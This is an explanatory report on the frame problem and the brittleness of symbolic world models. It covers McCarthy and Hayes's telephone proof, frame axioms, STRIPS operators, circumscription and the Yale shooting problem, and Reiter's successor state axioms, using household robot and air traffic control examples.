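# The frame problem and the brittleness of symbolic world models in robots and air traffic control

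## What is a symbolic world model, and how can it go wrong?

A symbolic world model is a set of explicit statements about particular things, which a computer program consults and updates in order to act. A household robot may have a model of the rooms and furniture around it, and an air traffic control computer has one of the aircraft in its region. The idea dates from the early years of artificial intelligence research. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) started from the premise that a program needs a general representation of the world to act intelligently. But the world keeps changing after it has been described, so a robot may go to the wrong room because it relies on a description that was accurate an hour earlier.

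### Two small models

Here is a model of a robot, two rooms and a box, small enough to check by eye:

```
at(Robot, Study)
at(Box2, ClockRoom)
joins(Door1, Study, ClockRoom)
open(Door1)
color(Box2, Red)
```

The first line means that the robot is in the study, the third that door 1 joins the study to the clock room, and the others follow the same pattern. And here is one entry, invented and much simplified, from the store of an air traffic control computer:

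```
callsign:          Flight 123
transponder code:  4271
route:             Boston - Albany - Buffalo - Chicago
cleared altitude:  35,000 feet
```

The callsign is the name pilots and controllers use on the radio. A transponder is a device in the aircraft that answers a radar's signal with a four-digit code. The cleared altitude is the height at which a controller has allowed the pilot to fly.

`Box2` and `Flight 123` are symbols, strings of characters that a program can store, copy and compare. Each symbol stands for one particular thing in the world, a relation called reference. The characters don't determine what the symbol refers to, and the program can check the reference only through its sensors. If someone swapped the box for another of the same size and color, the model would stay the same.

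Some of these statements can stop being true. The box is in the clock room until somebody moves it, and the cleared altitude holds until the controller changes it. A property or relation whose truth can change over time is called a fluent. The fact that door 1 joins the two rooms is not a fluent here, though a designer who expected building work might make it one.

Actions change fluents. A planning program needs to have, for each action, the conditions under which the robot can perform it and the effects it will have. To push the box from the clock room to the study, for example, the robot must be in the clock room and the door must be open; afterwards the robot and the box are both in the study. In the situation calculus, a logical notation for reasoning about change, a situation in the modern version is a finite sequence of actions, the history of what the robot has done so far. Call the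 empty sequence, before the robot has done anything, S0. Driving to the clock room gives S1, and then pushing the box back to the study gives S2. Each fluent takes the situation as an extra argument, which fixes the point in the history at which it holds, so that `at(Box2, ClockRoom, S0)` and `at(Box2, Study, S2)` can both be true without contradiction. (The original definition, by McCarthy and Hayes, was grander: the complete state of the universe at an instant, about which a program could only ever have some of the facts.)

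The word "state" has a more modest meaning in robot planning. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on robots that combine learning with symbolic planning, gives the usual definition:

$$s_t = \{p \in P : p(\xi_t) = 1\}$$

Here $P$ is the finite set of statements that the model's vocabulary allows, $\xi_t$ is the physical condition of the robot and its surroundings at time $t$, and the symbolic state $s_t$ is the set of statements in $P$ that are true at that time. Many physical arrangements share one symbolic state. For example, moving the box from one corner of the clock room to another leaves $s_t$ unchanged. Planners commonly treat a statement absent from $s_t$ as false. This is convenient when searching through possible plans but unsuited to camera data because, as Quartey points out, failing to detect a book is not evidence that there is no book.

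Data association is the task of deciding which stored object, if any, a new observation belongs to. When the robot enters the clock room and its camera picks up a red box, the robot has to decide whether this is `Box2` or a box with no entry yet. This is harder than matching descriptions, because several objects may fit "the red box" and moving an object can change its description. Air traffic controllers face a similar task in radar identification, which the Federal Aviation Administration's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* defines as the process of establishing that a target on the radar comes from a particular aircraft. The FAA calls a target "associated" when its display includes a block of data with the flight's identification and altitude.

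Some things inside a machine carry information about the world without being symbolic world models. A thermostat's reading of 19 degrees, for example, is about whatever room the thermostat is in. If someone carries the thermostat from the study to the clock room, the reading changes and no record remains of how warm the study was. Because the reading contains no names, it cannot have the wrong name attached to it, but it is also useless for questions about any other room.

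The weights of a neural network are numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted in training and determine how the network responds to any input. A vision network's weights can encode a great deal about what boxes look like in general, but normally no weight stands for box 2, and the same weights would be used in any house. When somebody moves the box, there is therefore no single entry to correct. Facts about this particular box can still reach the network through its input, such as a camera image or a written description. Quartey notes that a robot's network that turns camera images directly into movements may use the fact that the gripper is holding a book without exposing that fact in a form that a planner can read.

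### Sensing, updating, planning, acting

Suppose someone asks the robot to bring box 2 to the study. The program reads the sensors, updates the store and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to one containing `at(Box2, Study)`. The robot carries out the first action, and the cycle repeats.

Updating has two parts. The program first predicts what its action will have done, then corrects the prediction against what the sensors report. In Quartey's notation, with $W$ for the model, $A$ for the action and $o$ for the new observation:

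$$\widehat{W}_{t+1} = F(W_t, A_t), \qquad W_{t+1} = U(\widehat{W}_{t+1}, o_{t+1})$$

The prediction is where the box should be if the push worked. If the wheels slipped, the program can detect this only from the observation. Similarly, a command to close the gripper is poor evidence that the gripper now holds anything. A program that skips the correction step will keep planning as if all its actions had succeeded.

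The robot needs a stored model because most of what matters to a plan is out of sight when the robot makes it. When the robot is in the study, its camera can't show the box in another room that its plan depends on. Without `at(Box2, ClockRoom)` in the store, the robot can only wander until a red box comes into view. The air traffic computer has an even stronger reason to store a model. To warn of a conflict, it must work out where Flight 123 will be in ten minutes, and radar can't show an aircraft's future position.

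Some planners also store guesses. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes household robots that receive requests such as heating a chicken burger when no burger is in view. The system uses a language model to propose, for example, that a plate may be in a certain refrigerator. It stores this statement as unverified, along with the conditions for checking it, which are that the robot is at the refrigerator and the door is open. The planner can then plan a trip that both advances the task and tests the guess.

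People easily form rough expectations about what they cannot see, but these are hard to write down. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, part of a 1984 lecture, John McCarthy said that he could see only part of the front of a person in the audience. He had a vaguer idea of the person's back, but he still did not expect it to stick out two feet. Five exact statements about a box cannot express this kind of vague knowledge.

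Working models contain more than five statements but look similar. *OntoPlan* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) keeps rooms and the connections between them in one layer, and objects, their conditions and their locations in another. The program updates the second layer as observations come in and actions take effect. For one house with 31 rooms and 388 objects, the store held 2,908 statements, which general rules expanded to 19,394. One such rule places anything the robot is carrying in the same room as the robot, so nobody has to record the room separately.

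Across 150 household tasks, the system succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 27% for the best rival, which gave a language model its description of the building as text. This is a good result for planning from a correct model, but the experiment didn't test whether the system could keep the model correct. The researchers filled the store from ready-made annotations, assumed that everything in the scene was observable, and checked the plans by simulating their effects on the symbols. These conditions are less likely to hold in a real house.

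### Brittleness

A program is brittle if it fails abruptly, rather than gradually, when conditions differ from those its designer assumed. Expert systems are programs that hold a specialist's knowledge, often as a set of rules. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called them brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually cannot detect when they have left it.

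McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. Physicians answered its questions about symptoms, laboratory results and suspected organisms, and it recommended antibiotics. By McCarthy's account, it scored better than medical students, interns and practicing physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease who had to work in the same question-and-answer format. But it had no terms for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It also had no variables that could stand for a patient, so it could not compare one case with another.

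Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who argued that robots could do without stored world models, pointed out that if a physician told MYCIN a patient was bleeding from a ruptured aorta, the program would search for a bacterial cause.

McCarthy's own example is less lurid and perhaps more instructive, since it falls within the program's subject. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. Researchers came to understand the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and the program returned "unrecognized response" when given its name. That response is unhelpful, but it at least lets the user see that something is missing, whereas the cholera advice looks exactly like good advice. Xiao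 and colleagues use the term "silent failures" for the counterpart in robots, where a robot may carry out a plan that rests on a wrong assumption about an object or an action.

None of this harmed anyone. MYCIN never went into regular use, and McCarthy expected that a physician would have the common sense to treat the diarrhea as well. *Common Sense Knowledge* explains that MYCIN also never had to predict what a treatment would do, because its rules led straight from the facts about a patient to a treatment. Robots cannot avoid prediction, because a program that plans must work out the effects of its own actions in a world where objects move and sometimes appear or vanish.

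### Stale facts, misreference and missing knowledge

The failures of symbolic world models fall roughly into three kinds: stale facts, misreference and missing knowledge. This classification is the report's own, and the examples that follow are invented.

A stale fact is a stored statement that was true and no longer is. For example, a cleaner moves box 2 from the clock room to the basement overnight. No sensor detects the move, so `at(Box2, ClockRoom)` stays in the store, and in the morning the robot makes a valid plan to go to the clock room for a box that is no longer there. In air traffic control, a controller tells Flight 123 by radio to climb from 35,000 to 37,000 feet, gets another call, and never enters the change in the computer. The computer then keeps checking for conflicts at 35,000 feet after the aircraft has left that altitude.

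Misreference occurs when a name in the model is attached to the wrong thing, to two things or to nothing. Suppose the cleaner also left a different red box where box 2 used to stand. The robot finds a red box in the expected place, and the program matches it to `Box2`. Looking again would have corrected the stale fact, but it makes this error worse because each new observation adds accurate information about one box to the entry for another. In air traffic control, the same error can occur when another pilot mistakenly sets the transponder to 4271, Flight 123's code. The computer then puts Flight 123's label on that pilot's aircraft. When the controller tells Flight 123 to turn left, the labeled target keeps flying straight.

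Missing knowledge is a fact or rule that the task needs and nobody supplied. Suppose box 2 is full of books and too heavy for the robot to push, but the model contains nothing about weight. The push fails, and the program plans again from the same statements and produces the same push. Similarly, suppose the air traffic computer predicts Flight 123's position along its route without accounting for thunderstorms. When the pilot flies around one with the controller's permission, the aircraft leaves its predicted path. This can happen even if every statement in the flight's entry was true and attached to the right aircraft when the computer made the prediction.

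These kinds of error can overlap. If box 2 had been propping door 1 open, pushing it away would let the door swing shut, and `open(Door1)` would become a stale fact because nobody had supplied a rule about propped doors.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* distinguishes the logical frame problem from a wider philosophical one, the relevance problem. The logical problem is how to state in logic what actions do without also listing everything they leave unchanged. The relevance problem is how a reasoner finds the beliefs that bear on what has just happened without examining all its beliefs. Both concern keeping statements true through change, so they bear most directly on stale facts. A full solution to either could still leave a robot with the wrong red box.

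## Why must logic be told what an action leaves unchanged?

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the logical frame problem in 1969 while trying to prove that one person could telephone another. They wanted a program that would use its stored statements to prove that some sequence of actions would achieve its goal, and then carry out that sequence. The seemingly routine proof about the telephone call failed, which mattered because such a program does nothing without a proof.

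### The telephone call

P wants to talk to Q. P has a telephone and a phone book that lists Q, and Q is at home. The plan is to look up Q's number and then dial it. Write `result(a, s)` for the situation that follows when P performs action `a` in situation `s`. In simplified notation, and leaving out the premise that P's telephone is a telephone, McCarthy and Hayes started from these premises:

```
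1.  has(P, PhoneBook, S0)
2.  listed(Q, PhoneBook)
3.  has(P, PhoneBook, s) and listed(Q, PhoneBook)
        -> knowsNumber(P, Q, result(lookUp, s))
4.  knowsNumber(P, Q, s) and has(P, Telephone, s) and at(Q, Home, s)
        -> inConversation(P, Q, result(dial, s))
5.  at(Q, Home, S0)
6.  has(P, Telephone, S0)
```

The arrow means "if ... then", and the small `s` stands for any situation. Premises 3 and 4 describe the two actions, and the rest describe the initial situation.

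Let S1 be the situation after P looks up the number, and S2 the one after P dials. The program has to prove `inConversation(P, Q, S2)`. From premises 1, 2 and 3 it can derive `knowsNumber(P, Q, S1)`. To apply premise 4 in S1, it also needs `has(P, Telephone, S1)` and `at(Q, Home, S1)`. It has both facts for S0, but no premise lets it infer that they still hold in S1, so it can't complete the proof.

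People supply the missing step without noticing. In logic, however, `has(P, Telephone, S0)` and `has(P, Telephone, S1)` are separate statements, no more connected than "it is raining in Boston" and "it is raining in Chicago". A conclusion follows from premises only if it is true in every case where they are all true. The six premises don't rule out a case where the telephone vanishes as P opens the phone book.

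McCarthy and Hayes got the proof through by rewriting premise 3:

```
3'. has(P, PhoneBook, s) and listed(Q, PhoneBook)
    and has(P, x, s) and at(Q, y, s)
        -> knowsNumber(P, Q, result(lookUp, s))
           and has(P, x, result(lookUp, s))
           and at(Q, y, result(lookUp, s))
```

Now P still has whatever P had before looking up the number, and Q is still where Q was. They called these additions "quite ad hoc". The additions also cover only one action, so it still doesn't follow that P has the telephone after dialing, and a plan to call a second person would fail in the same way.

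### Counting the frame axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the same gap with two simpler actions, painting an object and moving it. Take box 2, which starts out red and in the clock room. One axiom gives the effect of each action:

```
color(x, c, result(paint(x, c), s))
at(x, r, result(move(x, r), s))
```

Suppose the robot paints box 2 blue and then moves it to the study. The box should end up blue and in the study, but these axioms prove only that it is in the study. They fix its color just after the painting, and as far as they go, moving the box might turn it red again. Two more formulas close the gap:

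```
color(y, c, s) -> color(y, c, result(move(x, r), s))
at(y, r, s)    -> at(y, r, result(paint(x, c), s))
```

A frame axiom is a formula stating that one action leaves one fluent unchanged. For example, one frame axiom expresses the fact that moving an object doesn't change the color of anything, and another that painting an object doesn't change the location of anything.

Two actions and two fluents make four pairs. In two of them the action changes the fluent, and the other two each need a frame axiom. With $n$ actions and $m$ fluents there are $mn$ pairs. If each action changes $k$ fluents, the number of pairs in which nothing changes is

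$$mn - kn = n(m - k)$$

If a robot has 10 actions and 100 fluents, and each action changes three fluents, its program needs 30 effect axioms and 970 frame axioms. McCarthy and Hayes gave the number of frame axioms as $mn$, the number of actions times the number of fluents, which is 1,000 here. The count can reach 1,000 because an action that changes a fluent for one object usually leaves it unchanged for others. Moving box 2 changes the location of box 2, but the program still needs a formula stating that box 3 stays where it is.

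A thousand formulas take up almost no space in a modern computer, but somebody has to think of them and revise the list whenever the robot gains an ability, since an eleventh action may require another 100. Frame axioms can also be false. The Encyclopedia gives the example of moving an object into a pot of paint, which changes its color. In classical logic, the designer can't fix this by adding the exception as another premise, because the old axiom would still prove that the color stayed the same.

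Frame axioms also make more work for the program. At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, where researchers were building a box-pushing robot called Shakey, Cordell Green had written a planner that worked entirely by proving theorems. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, a paper on the planner they were designing instead, thought its need for frame axioms was an even worse drawback than its inefficient search. Each time Green's program tried adding a robot move to a plan, it might have to prove again that a box was still in its place. Carrying one such fact through a ten-move plan takes ten proof steps, and the program repeats this work for plans it later abandons. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, made the same complaint and added that the program had to re-establish even properties that were irrelevant to the task.

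### Frames and "normally"

McCarthy and Hayes sketched two main ways out and worked out neither in full. One was to attach a number of fluents to what they called a frame. The designer would describe an action by the fluents it changes, and the program would presume that the others stayed the same. They took the idea from the assignment statement in programming languages:

```
location(P) := y
```

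When a computer runs this line, the variable `location(P)` takes the value `y` and every other variable keeps its value. Programmers don't write a line for each unchanged variable, because assignment always works this way.

The line lets P go anywhere, even through a locked door, so McCarthy and Hayes put `tryfor(y, x)` on the right-hand side, which equals `y` if P can get there from `x`, and `x` if P can't. They also saw a harder problem, that some fluents change independently at one time and together at another. For example, a box's location is independent of the robot's until the robot picks up the box. They thought the way programming languages nest blocks of code might help, but did not pursue the idea.

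Their other idea was an operator called `normally`. For the telephone call, they wrote a rule along these lines:

```
at(Q, Home, s) -> normally(inConversation(P, Q, result(dial, s)))
```

If `normally(X)` holds, and X is consistent with everything else in the store, the program may conclude `probably(X)`. Suppose someone adds a statement that the phone system is `kaput` when P dials, along with a rule that nobody gets into conversation over a broken phone system. X is then inconsistent with the store, so the program can no longer draw that conclusion. McCarthy and Hayes thought similar rules might handle many of the cases that call for frame axioms, such as the fact that Q is normally still at home after P has looked up a number.

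This is attractive because it allows for exceptions, but no procedure can decide in every case whether a statement is consistent with a set of such formulas, so a real program would have to settle for a partial check. Two `probably` conclusions can also contradict each other. McCarthy and Hayes expected such contradictions and thought they should trigger a search for their source. They warned that the ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless".

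Later in the paper they mentioned another approach, based on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's work on hypothetical reasoning. The program would carry every statement over into the new situation, add the effects of the action, and then remove whatever made the result inconsistent. After the painting, the program would briefly describe box 2 as both red and blue, and it would need some basis for dropping red rather than blue.

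Each of these proposals assumes by default that a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it, an assumption researchers now call the law of inertia. Stating it exactly required tools that did not exist in 1969, such as default logic and successor state axioms.

### Actions that fail

`normally` also addresses a different difficulty. Frame axioms concern what stays the same when an action succeeds, but the action may not succeed. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven things that could spoil the telephone call:

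- Someone may have torn out the page with Q's number.
- P may be blind.
- Someone may have deliberately inked out the number.
- The telephone company may have printed the wrong number.
- Q may have got the telephone only recently.
- The phone system may be out of order.
- Q may suddenly be incapacitated.

The last two are exceptions to premise 4 and the others to premise 3. A designer could add a condition to the premises for each exception, but anyone can think of an eighth. Each condition also makes the rule harder to use. Once premise 3 requires that P can see, the program has to prove that P can see before it can conclude anything from the fact that P looked up a number.

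The qualification problem is how to handle this endless list of conditions under which an action fails. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy gave the example of crossing a river by rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other. He also imagined giving someone the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The person suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. When told there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When shown the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak, and then that a sea monster might swallow it.

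McCarthy called this person a dunce, though an inventive one. The puzzle's wording doesn't exclude the bridge or the monster, so in strict logic the person has a point. Ordinary people assume the boat works unless they have reason to think otherwise, and McCarthy wanted a form of reasoning that would let a program do the same.

### Effects nobody listed

A successful action can also have effects that its description leaves out. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a teacup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard. The spoon comes out too, so its entry in the store needs to change along with the cup's.

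Frame axioms can make this worse. Suppose the robot puts the cup in the sink, and a frame axiom says that moving one thing leaves every other thing in whatever it was in. The program can then prove that the spoon is still in the cup and also still in the cupboard. McCarthy and Hayes gave a general law for the relation `in`, by which anything in the cup is also in whatever the cup is in, so the program can prove that the spoon is in the sink as well. If the store also contains a rule that nothing can be in the sink and the cupboard at once, it now contains a contradiction, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

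The ramification problem is how to capture an action's indirect effects. *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach* calls it the dual of the frame problem, since it concerns which facts must change after an action rather than which remain true.

Listing an action's indirect effects along with its direct ones can quickly multiply the laws needed, as Thielscher (1997) showed in *Ramification and Causality*. Suppose a switch belongs to $n$ circuits, each of which also has its own switch and light bulb. The effect of flipping the shared switch depends on its position and the positions of the other $n$ switches. A separate law for each combination makes $2^{n+1}$ laws, or 2,048 for ten circuits. Adding one more general law about the wiring could mean rewriting all of them.

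General laws are more compact, but they can leave open what an action changes. Suppose a circuit's light is on if and only if both switches are closed. Switch 2 is closed, switch 1 is open, and the light is off. Somebody then closes switch 1. The law must still hold afterwards, and it will if the light comes on, but also if the light stays off and switch 2 springs open.

A rule to change as little as possible doesn't determine which outcome occurs, since each changes one fluent besides switch 1. People expect the light to come on because they know switches control lights and not the other way round. "If and only if" doesn't express this direction. Thielscher added it with statements such as "closing switch 1 causes the light to come on, provided switch 2 is closed".

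### The STRIPS operator

The researchers at SRI had a robot to run, but Raphael (1970), in *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems*, admitted that the group had no solution to present and invited readers to send suggestions. In October of the same year, Nilsson and Fikes described a program that worked around the difficulty, called STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver).

STRIPS uses logic only for questions about a single state of the world, such as whether the robot can perform a given action or has reached its goal. To get from one state to the next, it edits the list of statements instead of proving theorems. The designer describes each action by an operator with three parts. The preconditions must hold before the action, the delete list gives the statements to remove, and the add list gives the statements to put in. Every statement the delete list doesn't affect carries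 over to the next state.

Here is the operator for going through a door, from Raphael, Duda and colleagues, in *Research and Applications*, the group's 1971 report on Shakey. The names are spelled out, and `any` matches anything:

```
goThroughDoor(d, r1, r2)

preconditions:   nextTo(Robot, d)
                 inRoom(Robot, r1)
                 joins(d, r1, r2)
                 unblocked(d, r1)
                 unblocked(d, r2)

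delete list:     at(Robot, any, any)
                 nextTo(Robot, any)
                 inRoom(Robot, any)

add list:        inRoom(Robot, r2)
                 nextTo(Robot, d)
```

Suppose the robot is in the study, next to door 1, and the door is clear on both sides. The planner can apply `goThroughDoor(Door1, Study, ClockRoom)`, which deletes the statement that the robot is in the study and adds one that it is in the clock room.

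The planner deletes `nextTo(Robot, Door1)` and then puts it back because the wildcard removes every `nextTo` statement about the robot. The robot may also have been next to a box in the study, and the wildcard removes that statement too, without the designer having to know about the box. The planner also deletes the robot's coordinates, given by `at`, without adding new ones, because the operator doesn't determine exactly where the robot will stop.

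Box 2's room and color appear nowhere in the operator, so they carry over without a frame axiom or proof. For the robot with 10 actions and 100 fluents, the designer writes ten operators, each listing a few changes, and omits the 970 action-fluent pairs in which nothing changes. This is close to the "frame" that McCarthy and Hayes had in mind. But STRIPS doesn't solve their original problem, which was how to express the law of inertia in logic. The assumption that unlisted facts stay the same is built into the procedure that edits the list, where the theorem prover can't reason about it.

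In *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), Fikes and Nilsson recalled that the logical difficulties had frustrated them and that they had wanted a planner that worked. They described their "solution" to the frame problem (the quotation marks are theirs) as "vague and flawed", and noted that other researchers took many years to make it precise.

### What the operator takes for granted

The 1993 paper calls the idea that an operator affects only what its delete and add lists mention the "STRIPS assumption". The designer therefore has to list every effect. If somebody leaves a book on top of the robot, `goThroughDoor` changes the robot's recorded location to the clock room but leaves the book's as the study. An operator can also omit effects that are easier to foresee. The 1971 operator for pushing a box to a given spot deletes no statement about doorways, so a doorway stays `unblocked` in the planner's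 model even if the box ends up right in front of it.

Nilsson and Fikes had dealt with part of this problem in their 1970 design. Suppose the program has worked out from the coordinates of two boxes that they are next to each other. When one box moves, the program must also discard that conclusion. Nilsson and Fikes proposed storing each derived statement with the basic statements it depends on, and checking that those basic statements were still in the model before relying on it. This works for conclusions the program has drawn itself, but it doesn't help with the book, because nobody told the program that the book's location depends on the robot's.

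STRIPS also assumed that only one action could happen at a time, that its effects were instantaneous, and that nothing changed except through the planned actions. The cleaner who moves box 2 overnight violates the last assumption, and a better delete list would not help because the robot has performed no action. Frame axioms have the same weakness. Looking up a number does not make Q leave home, but Q may go out for milk while P is looking it up, and premise 3' would still prove that Q is at home.

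The Shakey group knew that their robot would meet such changes. Raphael and colleagues planned a trial in which they would put a box that was not in the robot's model in front of a door on its route. The robot was to find the box with its camera, add it to the model and take another route. Fikes and Nilsson recalled that the state after an action often differed from what the planner had expected. They therefore wrote a second program to check, after each step, whether the statements that the rest of the plan depended on were still true.

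## Has the logical frame problem been solved?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logical frame problem is "more-or-less solved". STRIPS worked around it by building the law of inertia into a procedure. Expressing the same law in logic took roughly another twenty years, and the best-known early attempt allowed the conclusion that a gun had become unloaded without anyone touching it.

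### Monotonicity

In classical logic, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows after you add another, because a new premise can rule out cases in which all the premises are true but can't add any. Logicians call this property monotonicity. It suits mathematics, where a theorem stays proved when new axioms are added.

The law of inertia requires a logic in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions. If the robot moves box 2, which is red, the program should conclude that the box is still red. If the program then learns that the robot moved the box into a pot of paint, it should withdraw that conclusion. Writing every exception into the premises is impractical, as it was for the telephone call, because the list has no end.

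Around 1980, several researchers published logics in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. McCarthy proposed circumscription, Raymond Reiter default logic, and Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle a third system. Many people assumed these nonmonotonic logics would solve the frame problem, but for some years few people checked whether they did.

### Circumscription and the Yale shooting scenario

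McCarthy's idea was to write the law of inertia with an explicit exception clause:

```
holds(f, s) and not abnormal(f, a, s) -> holds(f, result(a, s))
```

Here `f` stands for any fluent, so one formula covers all of them. `abnormal(f, a, s)` means that something about doing `a` in situation `s` stops `f` from being true. By itself the formula is useless, because the program would first have to prove that `abnormal(f, a, s)` is false. Circumscription adds an axiom that restricts `abnormal` to the cases the other axioms require.

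Circumscription discards every case whose set of abnormalities could be made smaller without breaking an axiom. (Logicians call a case that satisfies all the axioms a "model", but the word has a different meaning in "world model".) A conclusion has to be true only in the minimal cases that remain. This makes the logic nonmonotonic. If the designer adds that moving a box into paint is abnormal with respect to its color, the old minimal cases violate the new axiom, and other cases become minimal.

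McCarthy applied this to blocks that a robot could move and paint, hoping that in every minimal case the other blocks would keep their places and colors. They did not. The simplest demonstration of what goes wrong came from Yale University, where Hanks and McDermott, in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried the method on a story with three events. Somebody loads a gun, waits a while, and then shoots a person with it. Besides the law of inertia, they needed three axioms, given here in simplified notation:

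```
1.  holds(Alive, S0)
2.  holds(Loaded, result(load, s))
3.  holds(Loaded, s)
        -> holds(Dead, result(shoot, s)) and abnormal(Alive, shoot, s)
```

The person is alive at the start, loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting with a loaded gun kills the person, which is an exception to the rule that living people stay alive. No axiom gives waiting any effect. Call the situations after the three events S1, S2 and S3. Two minimal cases satisfy the axioms:

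| | S1, after loading | S2, after waiting | S3, after shooting | What is abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended case | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | being alive, when the gun is fired |
| Unintended case | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded | alive | being loaded, during the wait |

Each case has exactly one abnormality in this sequence of events. At least one is unavoidable, because with none the gun would still be loaded in S2, and axiom 3 would then make the shooting abnormal. Circumscription prefers one case to another only if the first case's set of abnormalities is contained in the second's, and neither of these sets contains the other. Counting abnormalities wouldn't help either, since both cases have the same number.

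The seemingly absurd unintended case comes from the same reasoning as the intended one, but working backward from the end of the story. If the shooting was normal, the person survives, and by axiom 3 the gun can't have been loaded in S2. It was loaded in S1, so something abnormal must have happened to it during the wait. Working forward from the beginning, one assumes instead that the wait was normal, so the shooting must have been abnormal. A conclusion has to be true in both minimal cases, so the program can prove that the person is alive in S2, but for S3 it can prove only that the person is alive or dead.

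Hanks and McDermott got the same two outcomes from default logic and from McDermott's own system. This was surprising because researchers associated multiple outcomes with conflicting rules. The standard example was Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. One rule makes Quakers pacifists by default, another makes Republicans non-pacifists by default, and the logic rightly leaves open whether Nixon was a pacifist. The shooting story has only one default rule, which conflicts with itself when the program applies it to different times in the story.

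An obvious repair is to prefer cases in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which selects the intended case. Yoav Shoham built a logic around this criterion, and Vladimir Lifschitz devised a version of circumscription that could express it. Hanks and McDermott accepted that both worked on the example but doubted that they achieved much. McCarthy had hoped for a general-purpose logic that would select the right conclusions by itself, but now the researcher had to know those conclusions beforehand and choose a criterion that produced them. Hanks and McDermott also pointed out that the criterion isn't always right, since after a wait of several years it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded.

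### From explanations to successor state axioms

Other researchers went back to classical logic and wrote different axioms. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, developed a proposal by Andrew Haas that starts from changes instead of actions. If a robot was holding an object and no longer is, it must have put the object down or dropped it:

```
holding(Robot, x, s) and not holding(Robot, x, result(a, s))
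    -> a = putDown(Robot, x) or a = drop(Robot, x)
```

Suppose the robot walks down the corridor with box 2. Walking is neither putting the box down nor dropping it, so the robot must still be holding it. Schubert called such formulas explanation closure axioms, because each one lists all the possible explanations of a change. One of them replaces many frame axioms, since only a few of a robot's many actions make it let go of something.

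Reiter showed in 1991 how to generate these axioms from the list of effects and merge the two. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, a set of lecture slides, go through the derivation. Take a fluent $F$ and an action $a$ that leads from situation $s$ to situation $s'$. Let $\gamma^+$ be the condition under which $a$ makes $F$ true, and $\gamma^-$ the condition under which $a$ makes it false. The effect axioms are

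$$\gamma^+ \rightarrow F(s'), \qquad \gamma^- \rightarrow \neg F(s')$$

Now assume that these cover every way in which $F$ can change. That gives two explanation closure axioms:

$$\neg F(s) \land F(s') \rightarrow \gamma^+, \qquad F(s) \land \neg F(s') \rightarrow \gamma^-$$

Provided that $\gamma^+$ and $\gamma^-$ are never true together, the four formulas are equivalent to a single one, the successor state axiom for $F$:

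$$F(s') \leftrightarrow \gamma^+ \lor (F(s) \land \neg\gamma^-)$$

In words, a fluent holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it held before and the action didn't make it false. To check one direction, suppose $F$ holds in $s'$. If it didn't hold in $s$, the action must have made it true, so $\gamma^+$ holds. If it did hold in $s$, then $\gamma^-$ must be false, because otherwise the action would have made $F$ false. The proof of the other direction is just as short.

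For the location of a box, the axiom is:

```
at(x, r, result(a, s))  <->
    a = move(x, r)
    or ( at(x, r, s) and not (a = move(x, q) for some room q other than r) )
```

Box 2 starts in the clock room. The robot paints it blue and then moves it to the study. Painting is not a move, so the box is still in the clock room after it is painted. By the first line, the move puts it in the study. It is no longer in the clock room, because the robot has moved it to a different room. Box 3 stays where it was, because the robot moved only box 2. The program does need a few routine axioms saying that different names stand for different actions, boxes and rooms, but nobody has written a formula about painting and locations.

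The theory now also gives the right answer to the Yale shooting problem. The axiom for `Loaded` lists loading as the only action that makes the gun loaded and no action that unloads it, so the gun is still loaded after the wait and the shot kills the victim. McCarthy and Hayes's telephone proof also works if no action in the theory takes away P's possessions, because P then still has the telephone after looking up the number.

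For a robot with 10 actions and 100 fluents, Reiter's method needs 100 successor state axioms and 10 precondition axioms, compared with about 1,000 frame axioms. The successor state axioms are short, since the length of each is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect its fluent. If each action changes three fluents, the 100 axioms together describe only 30 effects. Adding an eleventh action means writing one precondition axiom and revising three successor state axioms.

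The logic is still monotonic. To allow for the pot of paint, the designer has to add the new effect to the list and regenerate the axiom for color, because adding a premise isn't enough. A conclusion can therefore be withdrawn, but only by editing the theory, which happens outside the logic.

McIlraith (1997) showed in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* that a more careful form of circumscription, which minimizes fluents in a fixed order of priority, yields exactly Reiter's axioms in theories without indirect effects.

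### The frame default

Reiter had already proposed a different solution in 1980, in the paper that introduced default logic. He called it the frame default:

$$\frac{F(s) \;:\; \mathsf{M}\,F(s')}{F(s')}$$

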